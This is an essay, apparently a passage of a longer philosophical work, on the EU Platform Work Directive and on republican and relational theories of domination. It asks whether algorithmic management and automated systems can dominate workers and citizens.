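The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 tries to make platforms both more answerable and easier to check. It applies to people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Among other things, it requires member states to ensure that:

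- a human being takes any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account;
- if an automated system made or supported such a decision, the platform gives written reasons by the day it takes effect and names a contact person who can discuss it;
- the platform replies in writing within two weeks if the worker asks for a review;
- the platform employs enough trained people with the authority to override automated decisions, and doesn't punish them for using it;
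- the platform corrects decisions that infringe workers' rights, or pays compensation if it can't, and changes or abandons the system if that is necessary to prevent more of them.

The rules on human decisions, reasons and reviews mainly make platforms answerable. They give the courier somebody who can understand her complaint, but that person works for the platform. A manager might approve every suspension the software recommends. Even a conscientious manager could have much the same power over her as a human dispatcher, and the platform must reply to her complaint but can still reject it.

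The duty to correct decisions that infringe her rights gives her more control, because a court can enforce it. How much control depends on her rights, so the directive's rule on employment status may be just as important. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume they are an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees usually have some protection against unfair dismissal, which may let them challenge the grounds for losing their work as well as the procedure.

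The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as freedom of association. A courier who can rely on this has less reason to watch what she says to a union organiser. The directive's rights to explanation and review don't cover workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation, but its rule on human decisions does.

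Directives require governments to change national law, and workers generally can't enforce them directly against a private company. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put this one into effect. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported the next day that only four had done so. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged member states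 to act quickly, and Simet and Bacciarelli note that late ones risk fines.

A courier in a country that is late in implementing the directive still has some protection under the EU's general data protection law, which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. But if her country has no equivalent of the directive's stricter rules, she has to ask her government for them, because complaining to the app or the platform's managers won't get them.

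## Theories that locate the wrong in structure or rank

A courier in a country that is late in implementing the directive can blame the platform or its software, but also the law and the labour market, which leave her no better way to pay her rent. Some philosophers think that laws, norms and markets can themselves dominate people. If they are right, she may be dominated even if nothing around her meets the conditions for being a dominator. Kolodny thinks that people with a master mainly object to having another human being above them, and a machine can't be above anyone in this sense.

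### Being unable to avoid a boss

One argument for structural domination goes back to nineteenth-century labour reformers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as an argument about someone who has not yet taken a job. A woman with no land, tools or savings, for example, can't earn a living without working for an employer. No employer has power over her yet, but any she worked for would have unchecked power over her. She isn't free to avoid having a boss, and no particular boss can explain this because she doesn't have one yet. The reformers therefore blamed the way the economy was organised.

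In *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), Rafeeq Hasan rejects what he calls the dyadic conception of domination, the view that domination is always a relation between two parties, such as a slaveholder and a slave. He argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. Some of his cases involve people who have no master but can't escape conditions in which someone could enslave them at any time. A free Black man in the United States before the Civil War was in roughly this position, because kidnappers could sell him into slavery.

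William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx's writing about markets. On Roberts's reading, markets restrict people's reasoning much as a master's will restricts a slave's. Whatever a producer thinks is worth making, she has to make what is most profitable or lose her business to competitors who do. She can't contest this arrangement from inside the market, since offering a better or cheaper product only keeps the competition going.

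### Gädeke's mugger

Gädeke's theory is about unequal standing. She begins with an armed mugger in a park and asks whom he dominates. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, that includes a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, which seems far too broad. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination seems to depend on interference, and republicans lose what made their theory distinctive. Pettit's awareness condition limits the first answer to people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke thinks this doesn't solve the problem.

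Gädeke's solution is to ask whether the mugger's power would survive a change in circumstances. In a society of equals, he may be able to rob a woman because nobody else is nearby, but he loses this power when other people arrive. Gädeke calls such power opportunistic and doesn't count it as domination. In a sexist society where people regard mugging women as normal, passers-by do nothing and the courts let the muggers go. His power over women is robust there, because it doesn't depend on finding one alone. He dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, since he would be punished for robbing them.

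Women he hasn't noticed are also worse off than the men. Gädeke says they suffer systemic domination, which means shared norms and practices give them lower standing and little say in those norms. This is true even of a woman who avoids men altogether.

The idea also helps with the case of the heir who has never heard of the enslaved man she inherited. Gädeke can agree with Pettit that the heir doesn't dominate him yet, and add that he suffers systemic domination in any society with slavery, whether or not the heir ever learns he exists.

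The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses the roles in the mugging example. A man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he has unchecked power over his victim, but the law protects the slaveholder's property and treats the robber as property. Gädeke's theory explains why many people would hesitate to call the robber the dominator.

Gädeke's theory does less well with kidnapping. A man in an equal society might keep a woman in a hidden cellar for ten years, while the police do all they can to find her. She would need his permission to eat or turn on the light. Gädeke calls an enduring kidnapping a limiting case, and says we should ask why neighbours noticed nothing and the police failed. In some cases the answer will be prejudice or indifference. But he may just have hidden the cellar well, and it is hard to believe that he would not be dominating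 her in that case.

### Where power comes from and where domination happens

Pettit and Lovett reply that structures make domination possible but do not dominate anyone. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master". A law that puts wives in their husbands' charge gives husbands dominating power, but an unmarried woman is only at risk of coming under that power. Lovett imagines an island where the slaveholders repent and sail away. The people they enslaved may go hungry for years because of the effects of slavery, but on his view nobody dominates them any longer.

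Gwilym David Blunt clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing the sources of domination from its sites. A source is where the power comes from. A neighbour's power from a huge stockpile of weapons has a personal source, whereas a husband's power under an unequal marriage law has a social source. A site is where the domination takes place, which may be between two agents or between a person and an institution. Pettit and Lovett accept that domination often has social sources, but they think its site is always a relationship between agents. Hasan thinks the site can be the institution.

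Gädeke is closer to Pettit than her terminology suggests. She denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting within it. In the sexist society, these people include everyone who goes along with the norms. She calls them peripheral agents and says they sustain the domination without being dominators themselves.

Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer shows that it can be hard to choose between these descriptions. The greengrocer, who lives in communist Czechoslovakia, puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. He is under the regime's power and also helps to extend it. A structural theorist may say that the ideology dominates people through him. A defender of the standard view will say that the country's leaders dominate people through the ideology. The standard view seems right for a state with a central government and secret police. It is less convincing for the racial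 hierarchy of the American South, which ordinary white people did much to maintain by living as their neighbours did. But legislatures and sheriffs also enforced much of that hierarchy, so republicans can name some dominators in this case.

Hasan objects that the standard view makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a bandit, since both have unchecked power to interfere and differ only in how they got it. Pettit can accept this, because he thinks muggers can dominate people. If legal backing mainly makes the slaveholder's power wider and harder to escape, Pettit's theory can explain why slavery is so much worse than a mugging. But if the insult of having one's whole society approve is part of the domination, his theory leaves something out.

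The dispute may have little effect on what governments should do. Pettit holds that people can complain to the state about a structural injustice even when nobody has committed an offence. So he and the structural theorists can both ask the state to reform labour law. They disagree about whether the woman with no savings is unfree already or only likely to become so.

Gädeke also separates being part of a structure from being at fault. She argues in *Who Should Fight Domination?* that dominators, peripheral agents and even the people they dominate share a political responsibility to undermine domination, which is distinct from moral responsibility for their actions. On this theory, wherever there is domination, some people are responsible for undermining it, but they are not necessarily to blame for it.

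### When too much counts as domination

Dropping the requirement that a dominator have a will worsens the problem of counting too many things as domination. Nobody chose the grammar of English, and no speaker can change it alone, but it limits how people can express themselves. Customs about queueing and dress also limit what people can do. If all such things dominate, then everyone is always dominated.

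Gädeke answers that only some norms create unequal standing. Language constrains its speakers, but it usually doesn't give power to some by taking it from others, and anyone who speaks it can help to change it. She can also point out that her theory finds less domination than Pettit's in some cases, since it doesn't count ordinary criminals as dominators. She thinks counting them damages the republican idea of freedom. Even the best state can only make robbery unlikely, so if every possible robber dominated his potential victims, the most a state could offer would be a low probability of interference. Republicans accuse their opponents of settling for exactly that.

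Hasan narrows the idea by requiring some claim to legitimacy. On his view, a gangster who demands protection money doesn't dominate shopkeepers, because society doesn't regard the gangster's power as legitimate. He says that slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had regarded it as legitimate. This requirement keeps the theory from covering too many cases, but it has a serious drawback. It implies that if everyone on a plantation and in the surrounding country came to see slavery as a crime, while armed overseers kept it going, the enslaved people would no longer be dominated.

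Roberts's account of markets can't rely on unequal standing in the same way, since competition also constrains rich factory owners. It has to rely on how little the market leaves people to decide and how hard it is to contest. These are matters of degree, so the account need not imply that every market dominates everyone. But it gives up much of the republican contrast between slaveholders and storms. As with a storm, nobody needs the market's permission, and pleading with it is useless. The remaining difference is that people made the market and could change it. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for reforming markets, but a weaker reason to say that living under a market resembles living under a master.

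### Software as part of a structure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, using an example from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, that warehouse workers whose bosses are algorithms may be a modern case of mastery without a dominating agent. The company still controls the software, but if every warehouse firm uses similar software, a manager who relaxes the targets may lose contracts to a rival, and the workers may then lose their jobs anyway. On Roberts's reading, Marx would say that the market is now setting the pace for managers and workers alike. Pettit can still say that the company dominates its workers, because it can decide which of them to dismiss and can accept lower profits for a time. The two explanations are compatible, and a worker who wants slower targets probably needs both.

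Bernd Hoeksema argues that domination in digital space also calls for a structural account. Google and Uber are agents, so Pettit can count them as dominators. But a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes it hard for anyone to leave on their own. A driver can delete the app, but this offers little protection if all the passengers are on the platform. The same is true of a user who refuses the terms when all their friends have joined. Breaking one company's hold would not help for long if the next market leader ended up in the same position.

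For a structural theorist, people can be dominated through a powerful system regardless of whether it has experiences, can be morally responsible, or even has a functional will. A model that only sorts loan applicants can't be a dominator on Pettit's view. But if banks, landlords and employers all rely on its scores, and the scores keep one group of people at the bottom with no say in the matter, Gädeke could describe those people as systemically dominated. This is an advantage of the structural view, because much of the software that affects people's lives is this simple.

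Her theory is less helpful about the most powerful systems. Gädeke sets aside any deity or alien whose power is so great that it doesn't need support from human norms. Among human beings, she argues, nobody gains robust power over others unless other people at least tacitly allow it. The passport machine fits this description as long as border guards enforce its decisions, but it no longer needs the guards once it controls the gates itself. If it also treats everybody alike, it doesn't raise some people's standing by lowering that of others. It is then unclear whether Gädeke's theory counts anyone as dominated, even though everyone has to live by the machine's decisions. On Hasan's view, the machine would apparently be mere force if nobody accepted its decisions as legitimate.

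A structural theorist could extend the theory to a machine by saying that it has a higher standing than everyone else. But a machine can have power over people without anyone looking up to it, and republicans can explain what is wrong with that power without mentioning standing.

### Kolodny on having a superior

Kolodny counts Gädeke as an ally because she emphasizes standing. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics of his book *The Pecking Order*, he says that her theory is really about social hierarchy. He finds it hard to make sense of domination without an identifiable person, group or thing that dominates. In the sexist society, the people who maintain the norms don't count as dominators on Gädeke's own view, and the men who benefit may have no power over a particular woman. Kolodny suggests that we could call these men a "dominant"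 group, but not a dominating one.

Kolodny thinks each of us has a claim not to be subordinate to another person. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he gives subordination three general features: the relationship is ongoing, it ranks one party above the other, and both parties are individual, natural persons. A natural person therefore can't be subordinate to a company, an artificial person or a force of nature.

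One person can rank above another by having power or authority over them, or by receiving more regard without having earned it. A person can also rank above another by having more power over third parties. Kolodny imagines a society in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones. He doesn't think refusing someone a lift interferes with their choices, but white people in this society can get others to help them and Black people can't. This gives each white person a higher position, even if no white hitchhiker has power over a Black one.

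Not every such difference is objectionable. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) gives the examples of teachers, whose authority covers only certain matters, and flight attendants, whose authority lasts only while passengers are on board. Kolodny calls features like these tempering factors. Another is being able to leave the relationship easily.

Icardi doubts that Kolodny's theory can account for an unemployed person who has no boss but still occupies a low position in society. She thinks Gädeke explains this case better, because systemic domination doesn't require an identifiable superior. Kolodny can answer, as he does in the hitchhiking case, that the unemployed person has less power than other people in the same society, and that each of those people is an identifiable superior.

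He restricts subordination to natural persons mainly because he thinks it makes little sense to rank a person against a collective. A woman can be her manager's inferior, but calling her the company's inferior sounds like a category mistake. He also suggests that our dislike of subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by human symbols and self-consciousness. On this account, people object to the state's hierarchy because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

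### Pettit's reply

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood their own examples. He describes their idea of domination as an unstable mixture of two complaints, one about being open to invasion and one about being inferior. In his view, words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person, not exposure to just any will.

Pettit answers that these words refer first of all to power. A master usually ranks above his slaves, but he does so because everyone knows what he can do to them. Slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons, so they can illustrate two different complaints. Pettit accepts that a company can't be a person's superior, but denies that this stops it from dominating them.

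Pettit also argues that Kolodny's theory makes too much depend on attitudes. As Pettit reads it, a stronger party subordinates a weaker one only if the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker party submits to it, for example by feeling fear or gratitude. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Under this theory, if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted the power that the law gave him over Nora, he would no longer subordinate her, though he would still dominate her. Pettit adds that a wife who could end her subordination by becoming defiant might seem to be at fault for not doing so.

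The example needs a small qualification. On Pettit's own summary, submission by the weaker party is enough for subordination. If Nora felt grateful to Torvald for not using his power, she would still be subordinate to him, however much he regretted having it. But Pettit's main point still holds. If Torvald regretted his power and Nora felt neither fear nor gratitude, Kolodny could not call their relationship subordination, even though Torvald could still change his mind and the law would support him.

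### Power without a superior

The standard examples don't show whether people object to power or to rank, because slaveholders and despots have both. A machine could have power without rank. Suppose a mayor who can cancel anyone's travel pass hands this power over to a system that nobody can influence. On Kolodny's theory, the residents no longer have a superior. Sparks and Jayaram's reason to welcome automation was that machines lack wills. Kolodny's theory gives a different reason, which applies even to a machine that has a will.

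On Kolodny's theory, a machine subordinates nobody if it treats everyone alike and nobody controls it. There is some truth in this, since many people would rather be refused by a machine than beg a mayor who enjoys it. But a machine may still create subordination among the residents, for example by letting some travel freely while others have to wait. Anyone who secretly controlled it would also be in a superior position.

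This has an awkward consequence for democracy. Kolodny thinks that officials are less likely to be our superiors if everyone has an equal opportunity to influence their decisions. When no one can influence the machine, opportunity is still equal, because no resident has more say than any other. If subordination were the only thing wrong with unchecked power, a resident would have no reason to prefer a system that she and her neighbours controlled together.

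The restriction to natural persons is also harder to defend for some machines than for companies. Ranking a woman against a company may be a category mistake because a company is a collective, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot foreman. It could give her orders, sit at the head of the table and require her to stand when it came in, while everyone else treated it as her better. Kolodny can reply that what she really resents is how the other people treat her. His idea about pecking orders might also explain why only other humans can be our superiors. But an explanation of how we came to dislike inferiority doesn't show that we can be inferior only to the creatures that first caused it.

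Kolodny can accept that the residents have some complaints. He believes that people also have claims against invasion and claims to have their lives improved, so the residents could object if the machine harmed them or if someone failed to help them. According to Pettit, he also allows that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable in itself, though he finds subordination more clearly objectionable. The residents could make that complaint about alien power even if the machine never cancelled a pass. But a storm can close the roads too, and Kolodny would have to explain why the machine is an alien power and the storm isn't. If he answers that the machine has a will, he faces the same question as the republicans about what a will requires.
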